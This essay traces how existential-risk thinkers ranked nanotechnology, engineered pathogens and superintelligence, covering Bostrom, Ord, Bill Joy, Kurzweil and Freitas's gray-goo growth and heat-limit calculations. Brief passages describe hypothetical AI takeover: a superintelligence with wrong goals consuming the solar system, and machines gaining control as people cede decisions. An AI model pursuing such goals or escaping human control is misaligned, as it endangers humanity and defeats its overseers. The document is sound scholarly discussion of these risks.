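# How superintelligence displaced nanotechnology and engineered pathogens as the leading existential risk

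## What do "existential risk" and "leading risk" mean here?

An existential risk is, roughly, a danger that could end human history or ruin it for good. Since about 2000, the people who study such risks have worried mostly about technologies that were immature or did not yet exist, and the technology they fear most has changed. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) ranked the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly die out. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence and engineered disease. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, is a longtermist, someone who holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he gave artificial intelligence a 1 in 10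 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance. He gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology.

Both men were judging things that have never happened, and Bostrom wrote that he meant his ordering more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom defined existential risk by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a disaster would affect, from one person to all of humanity. Intensity is how badly it would affect them. He called a disaster endurable if its victims could recover, and "terminal" if it would kill them or cripple them beyond recovery. For example, the theft of a car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent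 life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

Risk in this sense depends on what people have reason to believe at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it had some reason to fear that outcome. By the same logic, a machine that later proves impossible to build could still have been a real risk when someone ranked it.

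The definition also includes catastrophes other than extinction, for reasons the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never to return, or a totalitarian government might take permanent control of the world. People would still be alive, but the loss could be nearly as great as in extinction. Extinction is also an awkward marker of catastrophe because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only a premature end can count. If humans evolved into another intelligent and sentient species, that need not be a loss at all.

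Bostrom distinguished four kinds of existential risk. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch" humanity survives but never develops much further. In a "shriek" it develops into something narrow and undesirable, and in a "whimper" an advanced civilization slowly loses the things people value. His ranking, which puts nanotechnology first, covers only the bangs, and he lists flawed superintelligence again among the shrieks. Ord's figures cover anything that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, as MichaelA (2020) reports in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. The two lists therefore measure slightly different things. Ord's wider definition favors AI, which can ruin the future without killing everyone, but it doesn't obviously explain why nanotechnology stopped being a prominent concern.

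"Global catastrophic risk" is a broader and vaguer term than "existential risk". Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use it for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They set no exact threshold, but they say a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not count, while one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would. The Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars all qualify. Existential risks are the most severe global catastrophic risks. A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions of survivors, so a pathogen can rank very high as a global catastrophic risk and much lower as an existential one.

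US law defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom, whose definition includes a permanent world dictatorship. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress defined it only as the potential for human extinction, as Pielke (2024) points out in *Global Existential Risks*. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) used the same definition in their risk assessment for the research organization RAND, written in response to the act.

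People who value future generations consider extinction far worse than even the worst disaster with survivors, because survivors can have descendants. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains ten trillion stars, and that ten billion people could live around each. It could then support 10²³ people at once, and every second of delay in settling it would forgo more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, because galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can shift the date of settlement by only years or decades. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A catastrophe that set civilization back ten thousand years would therefore be a very small loss compared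 with one that ended it. This conclusion depends on counting people who might never be born. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which only those who exist or will exist matter. On that view, if nobody now alive would live to enjoy the settled galaxies, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people of the time, a huge disaster but one in the same range as poverty and disease.

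### The three technologies

Nanotechnology here means molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. It has little to do with the fine powders and coatings that industry sells under the same name. Its central device is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds structures, perhaps including copies of itself. Bostrom imagined bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt or other organic matter and multiply until they destroy the biosphere by eating it, poisoning it or blocking out the sunlight. Writers call this runaway replication "gray goo". Bostrom thought responsible engineers could prevent an accident, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. He worried more about someone releasing replicators on purpose, and about rival states racing to arm themselves with the technology.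 He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to design than a defense against it. Its makers would need no rare isotopes or large plants that an inspector could find.

An engineered pathogen is a disease agent that has been deliberately altered or designed, whether its release is an attack or an accident. Unlike assemblers, such agents already exist. Bostrom's example was a strain of mousepox that Australian researchers made by accident while trying to develop a contraceptive virus for mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Ord, speaking to Wiblin and colleagues, distinguished scientists who make germs more dangerous in order to study them ("gain-of-function" research), armies that develop biological weapons, and terrorists or cults that want to kill everyone. He thought that little of the extinction risk came from gain-of-function work,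 since the altered strains remain fairly close to wild ones. Intent raises the danger above that of natural disease, because a weapon designer can aim directly at killing, while evolution favors lethality only so far as it helps a germ spread.

Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every domain. One worry is that people will misuse it, but the better-known worry is that its makers will give it the wrong goals. In Bostrom's illustration, someone asks such a system to solve a mathematical problem. Without any malice, it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Ord explained the same danger by comparing humans with other animals. Humans, rather than orangutans or blackbirds, control what happens on Earth because of their intelligence and their ability to communicate and work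 together. A machine that surpassed them in these respects would take away the advantage that gives them control.

### The people who did the ranking

All three technologies also promised great benefits. Gene editing might slow or reverse aging, molecular manufacturing might make goods almost free, and a well-designed superintelligence might help with everything else. In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), SJ Beard and Emile Torres trace the field's beginnings to people who wanted these technologies and so had to ask how humanity could survive them.

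Those people were transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The extropians were an especially optimistic group of transhumanists in the 1990s who gathered around the philosopher Max More's magazine *Extropy* and an email list.

The Foresight Institute is a California nonprofit founded in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. Its founders were Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular manufacturing.

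Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and his backers created the Singularity Institute. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is best known for its work on the dangers of superintelligence.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with initial money from James Martin (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). The institute brought philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists together to study big questions about the future, and it closed in 2024.

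Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on these principles, credits Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill with getting the movement going. Many effective altruists, though not all, are longtermists.

These groups overlapped heavily. Bostrom wrote on transhumanist values before he ran the Oxford institute. Ord worked there, Drexler joined its discussions, and Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of the book that Bostrom edited with Cirkovic. Beard and Torres treat the transhumanists and the effective altruists as separate waves of research, but say that many scholars moved from one to the other without a strong change in mindset. The Oxford institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director in its first years. So few people were involved that a handful changing their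 minds could reorder the field's concerns, and agreement between two of these groups is weak evidence that each reached its view independently.

### Three senses of "leading"

A risk can lead by having the highest stated probability. The evidence for this comes from rankings, surveys and published estimates, and is less precise than it looks. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, a researcher who examined the figures in a forum post, doubted that even this range was wide enough. He also could not tell whether "unaligned artificial intelligence" covered only systems that seize power for themselves or also systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner. Rankings also depend on how an author groups risks. Ord put nanotechnology in a category of "other" man-made risks, together with dystopias, hostile aliens, microbes brought back from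 other planets and radical scientific experiments. He gave the whole category a single figure, so readers can't tell where he would have placed nanotechnology alone.

A risk can also lead by getting the most attention in papers, conferences, jobs and career advice. In 2020, 80,000 Hours recommended seven problems to work on. The list began with AI and biological risks and included nuclear security and extreme climate change, but not nanotechnology. Yet Ord's figure for his "other" category was about twenty times his figure for nuclear war or for climate change. The category had five members, so he must have considered at least one of them at least about four times as risky as either of those two listed problems. Bostrom and Cirkovic had warned in 2008 that attention is scarce, and that people who study dangers one at a time may focus on whichever are popular at the time and neglect others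 that are worse or easier to reduce.

Spending is another way to rank risks. Ord put engineered pandemics well above nuclear war, but Wiblin and colleagues noted that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, had just four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. That budget covers one treaty office and leaves out what governments spend on public health and biodefense. Spending can also differ from probability for good reasons. A donor wants to know what the next dollar will achieve, which depends partly on how tractable a problem is and partly on its neglectedness, meaning how few resources it already receives. MichaelA likewise noted that Ord's estimates mainly concern the scale of each risk and do not settle where anyone should give or work.

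Funding also affects which risks get attention, so the number of papers on a risk can be a poor measure of how much researchers feared it. According to Sandberg, members of the Future of Humanity Institute had discussed existential risk from AI for many years, and counted it among their greatest concerns, before it became a core part of their academic research. In the meantime, they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Their first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

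## What did Bill Joy warn of in 2000?

In April 2000, Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might together end the human species. His essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), abbreviated the three new technologies as GNR and treated them as a single problem with a single remedy. The previous October, he had given a shorter version as a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which later printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000).

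Few of the ideas were new, but such warnings seldom came from someone who had built so much of the modern computer industry. Joel Garreau (2000) wrote in the *Washington Post* report *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* that Joy wanted readers to think of Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb.

### From self-replication to mass destruction

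Joy started from the idea that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could all make copies of themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a replicator can multiply, so the harm can grow far beyond the original act. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), Joy compared such devices to influenza, which takes over part of a person's body to make more of itself and then passes to the next person.

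Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs had usually been large. Joy thought GNR technologies would need no large plants or scarce ingredients, because a design is only information and anyone with a fast enough computer could work on it. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", which would give individuals and small groups a power that only states had held. In *Killjoy* (2000), an interview with the online magazine Salon, he gave further reasons why these technologies would be harder to regulate than nuclear ones. They were advancing very fast, they were worth a great deal of money to private companies, and nobody could recall a replicator after its release.

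Joy's argument fits engineered pathogens best, because pathogens already replicate and a designer only has to alter them. In nanotechnology, knowledge alone would not be enough until someone had built a working assembler and others could get one.

Joy was also inconsistent about whom to fear. He told Salon that commercial companies did not worry him and that "crazy people" did, but he told Walker that he worried less about a megalomaniac than about an ordinary business venture causing a disaster no one had foreseen. The difference affects the remedy, since keeping dangerous tools away from the public does not prevent accidents at the firms allowed to have them.

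### Three different fears

Joy mentioned several worries about genetics, including modified crops and the splitting of humanity into unequal species, but he said his main one was that someone would create a "White Plague", by military design, by accident or in an act of terrorism. The name comes from a novel by Frank Herbert in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, builds and spreads a contagious disease that kills selectively.

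Joy's greatest fear about nanotechnology was gray goo. He quoted Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which had introduced him to the subject, on artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident might start this. He also expected people to build weapons that they could limit to one region or to people with particular genes, so an attacker would not have to be suicidal. People soon disputed whether the physics allows any of this. According to the online magazine Edge, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas answered Joy with 30 pages of calculations on how to detect and stop runaway nanorobots.

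Joy's warning about robotics differed sharply from his warnings about genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In the autumn of 1998, he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference and received part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski thought machines would gain control without seizing it. People would let them make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until society became too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". If an elite kept control instead, it would no longer need everyone else's labor, and might exterminate them or keep them like domestic animals.

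Joy's other main source was Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, which mostly died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. He argued that in a fully free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. But he added that governments could tax the robots' output to support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

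Kaczynski's machines do their jobs well, which is why people come to rely on them, and Moravec's robots are better competitors than humans. Neither scenario involves a machine that pursues a mistaken goal, like the one in Bostrom's example that turns the solar system into a calculating device. Joy mentioned robots that escape their makers' ethical constraints, but he took them from science fiction such as *Star Trek*. The robots also fit Joy's general argument poorly because neither scenario needs a malicious individual, or even self-replication, since people could become just as dependent on machines built in ordinary factories.

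They also led him to a different answer. When Salon asked about Moravec's view that humans should be proud to give way to a higher form of evolution, Joy replied that people can choose otherwise, and pointed out that most Western countries have a social safety net even though business might run more efficiently without one. That is a reasonable reply to a danger that comes from drift or market pressure, but it would be little help against a powerful machine whose builders had sincerely tried to make it safe and had got its goals wrong.

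### Why he expected them within a generation

Joy had known about nanotechnology for years without much alarm. He read Drexler's book in the mid-1980s and raised the ethical issues at a nanotechnology conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy wrote that this "radically changed" his opinion, and he now thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

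The same news changed his view of robots. Joy had expected Moore's law, the steady and rapid improvement in computer chips, to reach physical limits around 2010. Molecular electronics now seemed likely to keep it going for another 30 years, which would make computers a million times as powerful by 2030. He thought that would roughly match human-level computing power, so an intelligent robot might be possible by then.

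Both inferences were weak. A molecular switch is not a machine that builds things, and Joy linked the two mainly by arguing that molecular electronics would make so much money that investment would flow into nanotechnology of every kind. Nor would faster computers necessarily make robots intelligent. Joy wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and that software was fragile and clearly unable to "think". He had since changed his mind about intelligent machines, largely because of one piece of news about circuits.

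Intelligent robots seemed the most remote of the three dangers at the time, even to people who took them seriously. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, considered designer pathogens from college laboratories close at hand, put nanotechnological replicators at least one decade away and probably more than two, and expected robots that rivaled human intelligence to come last. At a Stanford University debate that April, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec called robotics the "underdog" of the three. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) endorsed Joy's concern about such dangers but doubted that a robotic world would arrive within its readers' lifetimes, if ever, citing the "relative failure" of artificial intelligence so far.

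In the essay, Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who thought humanity had a better than even chance of "making it through". Joy gave no probability of his own, and neither Leslie nor Kurzweil divided his figure among the three technologies.

### Relinquishment

Joy considered defenses and rejected them. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a sort of immune system of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a shield might attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought shields against engineered disease and robots would be just as dangerous, and would come too late. He gave Walker the more general reason that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every virus, including those nobody has seen before.

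Joy saw only one realistic alternative, which he called relinquishment. He argued that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous, and therefore limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. As Joy understood it, the country had realized that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so it was safer not to create them. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed.

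Joy wanted inspections to verify compliance, like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Scientists would swear something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He admitted that GNR research, unlike nuclear research, does not divide neatly into military and commercial work, and that companies would resist opening their secrets to inspectors. His precedent was also less encouraging than he made it sound, since the Biological Weapons Convention still had a tiny staff two decades later.

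Joy never said precisely which research should stop. When Garreau asked how he personally would halt the process, Joy began to talk about Sun's ethics and then gave up, saying, "I'm trailing off here." He suggested to Salon that companies might hold secret patents on dangerous discoveries, but also worried that this could make things worse.

### Kurzweil's reply and Joy's likely answer

Kurzweil agreed with most of Joy's diagnosis. He often defended Joy in public against people who thought the technologies impossible, and in his reply that October he disputed only how much to give up. He thought it unworkable to abandon all modern technology, as Kaczynski wanted, or whole fields, as Joy seemed to want. He argued that nanotechnology results from a trend toward smaller parts across all of industry, so a government could not cancel it like a single project, and any country that opted out would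 ruin its economy. A broad ban would also deny treatments to millions of people with cancer and other diseases. Worst of all, it would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

Kurzweil favored "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning bans on specific dangerous designs. He endorsed a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which replicators must get their instructions from a secure central computer. Biology allows no such safeguard because living things carry their instructions inside them. Kurzweil noted that this could make nanotechnology safer than biotechnology, although nanomachines might also be stronger and more intelligent than germs.

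Two of Kurzweil's objections are in tension. If nanotechnology depends on countless projects across industry, a hidden group without that industry's help would probably advance very slowly. The objection about secret work is much stronger for engineered disease, which he expected a routine laboratory to be able to create.

Others rejected relinquishment more bluntly. At Stanford, Moravec argued from Joy's own premise that if these technologies need no special materials and work on a small scale, the chance of stopping them is "essentially zero". In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the extropian philosopher Max More pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are relatively easy to detect. He called Joy's plan a "utopian fantasy", and a frightening one if anybody tried to enforce it.

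Joy's likely answer has to be inferred from his essay and interviews. On underground work, he could repeat his argument about biological weapons, that invention is the hard part and open research does it for terrorists. This argument works only if nearly everyone capable of the invention holds back, which More and Moravec thought impossible.

Kurzweil's other main evidence was the computer virus, which also replicates. Defenses had kept the damage to less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computing, and he expected people to respond far more vigorously to anything lethal. Joy thought that record was partly luck. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), he remarked that nobody had yet released a virus that erased people's disks, though it was easy to imagine someone doing so. A low average loss is also little comfort when a single failure could be final, because people can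 replace a computer after an attack and improve its defenses, but they could not do the same with the biosphere.

In practice, Joy and Kurzweil held similar positions. In October 2005 they jointly criticized the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They called for international agreements to limit such publications and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defenses against biological viruses, according to the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*. Joy was accepting a narrow limit of the kind Kurzweil favored and a large defensive program of the kind Joy himself had once dismissed.

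By then engineered disease had overtaken nanotechnology among Joy's own concerns, and superintelligence had played no part in the change. He had told Reiss that he stood by everything in the essay but was holding back a book of proposals because they did not satisfy him. In *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), he talked mostly about pandemics, for which his venture-capital firm had raised $200 million. He listed carbon nanotubes, a product of nanoscale science though not of assemblers, among his reasons for hope, and did not mention intelligent robots. He said he did not believe humanity would die out in the next 100 years, though it "could make a pretty big mess".

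### A wide list of dangers

Like Joy, the Cambridge astrophysicist and Astronomer Royal Martin Rees grouped the dangers together in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. He discussed nuclear war and terrorism, engineered germs, runaway nanomachines, superintelligent computers, environmental damage, asteroids and physics experiments that might go catastrophically wrong. Rees thought civilization had at most a 50 percent chance of surviving to 2100 without a severe setback. Severe setbacks include far more than extinction, so his figure is not comparable with Leslie's 30 percent.

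Rees was a very well-established scientist with no stake in the transhumanist hopes that had drawn others to the subject. His odds applied to the whole list, and he did not pick out one technology as the main threat. He was readiest to put a date on a biological disaster, betting $1,000 that by 2020 a single act of bioterrorism or a laboratory error would kill a million people.

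## How dangerous was gray goo, and could it be built at all?

Gray goo, Joy's greatest fear about nanotechnology, came from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In 2004 Drexler himself called the scenario an obsolete distraction, though he still expected molecular manufacturing to work and to be dangerous in war. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could build an assembler at all. If Smalley was right, neither a gray goo accident nor the military dangers Drexler expected could happen.

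### Drexler's assembler

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that living cells prove a molecular machine can follow a program and build other molecular machines. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins small molecules in the order they specify. Proteins are poor engineering materials, since they cook, freeze and dry out, so he expected engineers to use them only to build a second generation of tougher machines. These machines, which he called assemblers, would hold a large molecule in place, bring a small reactive one against a chosen spot, let the two bond, and repeat. He thought assemblers could make almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers, and that they would arrive within ten to fifty years.

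Drexler also estimated how fast a replicator could copy itself. It would need several arms, a tape of instructions, a device to read the tape and a simple computer. He allowed a billion atoms for all of this and assumed that the machine could place a million atoms per second, so a copy would take 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium needs to divide. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours, but if every copy also made copies, there would be more than 68 billion. If the raw materials lasted, the growing mass of machines would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two days.

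The raw materials would run out long before that. Living things are at risk because they contain both carbon and energy. Drexler thought that such machines could outcompete life, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, because an engineer can start again with better parts, while evolution works by small changes and has never been able to abandon proteins. Artificial plants with leaves only as efficient as solar cells could crowd out real ones and cover the world in inedible foliage.

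Drexler thought engineers could avoid this risk by building replicators that stop after a fixed number of copies. Researchers could also experiment inside sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would burn their contents if anyone broke in. But these measures would restrain only the people who adopted them. To stop everyone else, he proposed the active shield that Joy later rejected. He admitted that the shield would itself depend on assemblers, and that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system to stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He therefore expected a period of danger before any shield was ready.

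### How fast it could spread

Robert Freitas answered Joy with the first systematic attempt to quantify the danger. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he calculated how quickly replicators could turn all life on Earth into copies of themselves. He worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and so had a professional interest in the answer.

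Freitas began with the supply of carbon as the only limit. The world's living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and 23 percent of that is carbon. Replicators built mainly of carbon could therefore reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. He put the smallest plausible replicator at 70 million atoms, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and thought it might copy itself in about 100 seconds. Its descendants would then grow according to the formula

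M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, t is the time that has passed and τ is the replication time. The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the starting mass, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 76. The conversion would thus take 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

This formula assumes that each part starts work as soon as it is finished. If a machine has to be complete before it starts copying, the population doubles every 100 seconds, and the same growth takes about 109 doublings, or three hours. The difference hardly matters, since even at Drexler's slower rate of 1,000 seconds per copy, the same growth would take little more than a day if nothing limited it.

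Freitas then added physical limits on how fast the machines could spread and copy themselves. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 meters per second would need about a month to reach the whole world from a single site. This gives some protection against a laboratory accident, but an attacker could cut the time to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites. Scarce elements would also slow copying. Existing designs required far more sulfur than living things contain, and waiting for enough of it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, though a careful designer could probably choose other ingredients.

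Waste heat is a much stricter limit. Building each kilogram of machinery would give off about 100 megajoules, by an estimate of Drexler's that Freitas adopted. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so any given surface temperature sets a maximum rate at which the machines can work. Until they reach that rate they multiply freely. After that, each doubling builds twice as much machinery as the one before and gives off twice as much heat, so it has to take twice as long. The last doubling accounts for about half of this heat-limited phase. Freitas worked out how long it would take at various temperatures and levels of efficiency. These are some of his results, converted from seconds:

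| Average surface temperature | Waste heat of 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate monitoring would detect that much warming immediately, and he concluded that a spread slow enough to stay near this threshold would take about 20 months. That figure matches only the last doubling. The whole heat-limited phase would take about twice as long, more than three years. In his faster example, the Earth warms to an average of 27°C. The machines reach the heat limit when they make up 0.001 percent of the mass of life, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

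An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, since heat reveals fast replicators, while slow ones leave time to find them by other means. Freitas recommended that satellites watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, that governments start long-term research on defenses, and that all countries immediately stop building hardware that forages and copies itself. The heat limit only allows time for measures like these, because a planet almost 20°C warmer would be a catastrophe well before the machines had finished.

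Freitas also considered replicators that do not feed on living things. His claim that every scenario allowed early detection was weakest for one of these, "gray dust," which would leave much less time to respond. It would float in the air, take its carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. If winds spread it evenly, it could blot out the sun two days after a single machine was released. Instruments of the time could detect a dimming of 1 percent, but complete darkness would follow three and a half hours later. Freitas proposed launching tiny robots from a million sites to lower a net of very fine fibers through the whole atmosphere in about a day. He hoped that better dust monitors would give earlier warning, but nobody had built them.

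### Doubts on the Extropians list

The best contemporary criticism came from inside the movement, in a post that the cryptographer Hal Finney sent to the Extropians' email list that May. *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000) welcomed the numbers but called the conclusion far too comforting. Finney found the 20-month case absurd because it assumed that nobody would notice the machines until the climate changed, even if they had already consumed New York. His objection supports Freitas's conclusion as much as it weakens it, because people who noticed the machines sooner would have longer to respond.

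Finney's point about efficiency was more damaging. The figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram was for machines whose designers had not tried to save energy, but anyone planning a stealthy attack would try very hard to save it. Green plants already need only about 38 megajoules per kilogram. At 10, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks, and at the 0.1 that Drexler thought possible in theory, to minutes. Freitas had acknowledged the extreme case and replied that no known design came close to it. That is a fair answer for early replicators, but it becomes less reassuring as the technology improves.

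Finney also objected that detecting replicators does not stop them. To show that a defense was possible, Freitas had described 10²¹ microscopic robots that would enter and inspect every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas had set it against attackers less efficient than grass. Gray goo might have destroyed the world long before anyone could build such a system. Drexler had admitted in 1986 that there would be such a dangerous interval, and Freitas's calculation does not close it. Finney suspected that the Foresight Institute had made a political decision to play gray goo down.

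Kurzweil still saw a danger in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, where he imagined machines that spread thinly through the world's living matter before they start to multiply. They would then need about 50 doublings, or 90 minutes, to consume it. Spreading the machines in advance removes the delay from travel, but the heat would still be a problem. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting living matter that fast would set it on fire, which would still endanger anyone nearby.

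### Factories without free-living replicators

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing does not need replicators that can live in the wild. Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a New York nonprofit that he ran with Mike Treder.

In 1986 Drexler had pictured a rocket engine growing in a vat of fluid made milky by swarms of assemblers smaller than bacteria. The 2004 design was closer to an ordinary factory. Simple robot arms sit inside a box about as mobile as a desktop printer, which feeds them purified raw materials. An arm removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket, according to the press release *Grey Goo in Perspective* (Treder 2004). Production can still grow exponentially, because one factory can build another. *Design of a Primitive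 Nanofactory* (Phoenix 2003) had already described one that Phoenix thought could duplicate itself. But each copy is another stationary box that stops when its supplies run out.

A free-living replicator would need much more than this. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes CRN's list of five abilities that it would have to fit into one tiny package:

- moving through the environment
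- keeping out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals
- carrying a full set of blueprints and a computer to interpret them
- breaking down whatever it finds into simple raw materials
- building copies from those materials

A factory's arms need only the last, since the factory and its suppliers handle the rest. CRN concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of creating gray goo by accident. In 2000, Freitas had also thought an accidental origin very unlikely, because a machine that could digest every kind of living thing would take long and deliberate work to develop.

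This is a good answer to Joy's fear of a laboratory accident. It assumes engineers would choose the factory design, but they would have good reason to, since it is simpler and more efficient. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that specialists had begun to abandon small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier, so the paper was partly meant to bring the public up to date. He regretted giving the danger such a catchy name and not describing desktop factories sooner.

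The argument is much weaker against malice. Drexler granted that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, and said only that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering. CRN agreed that gray goo would have almost no military or commercial value, but it could imagine blackmailers using it and worried about irresponsible hobbyists like those who release computer viruses. Freitas objected that a safe way of manufacturing does not stop anyone from building dangerous replicators. He wanted governments to ban free-living replicators and regulate everything else according to its risk, as they do with explosives, from highway flares to nuclear bombs. Phoenix and Drexler also called for a ban. The specialists accepted that someone could in principle build a runaway replicator deliberately, but set the possibility aside because they thought few people would want one.

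### From accidents to arms races

CRN still wanted people to worry about molecular manufacturing, but mainly about dangers other than gray goo. In a statement carried by Nanotechnology Now, it warned that weapons unable to copy themselves would be worse and more imminent than gray goo, and that a focus on goo left more urgent problems unexplored. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) summarizes the center's list of risks, which puts an unstable arms race first and gray goo fourth, with crime and terrorism and the invasion of privacy in between. Phoenix had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years.

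A nanofactory would still be dangerous in war, even with the feature that prevents runaway replication. Factories that build factories could expand a country's arms production within days or weeks, so even a short lead might be decisive. At a Foresight Institute conference in 1997, Mark Gubrud compared this with the nuclear stalemate. He argued that two roughly equal powers with molecular manufacturing would each feel pressure to start a full military buildup before the other did. Once their forces were in close contact at sea and in space, whichever struck first would have the advantage. Gubrud thought that advanced AI would have the same effect if it fully automated military production.

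*War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that countries able to make everything they need at home would trade less and so have less reason to stay on good terms. They could also design, test and stockpile huge numbers of weapons cheaply.

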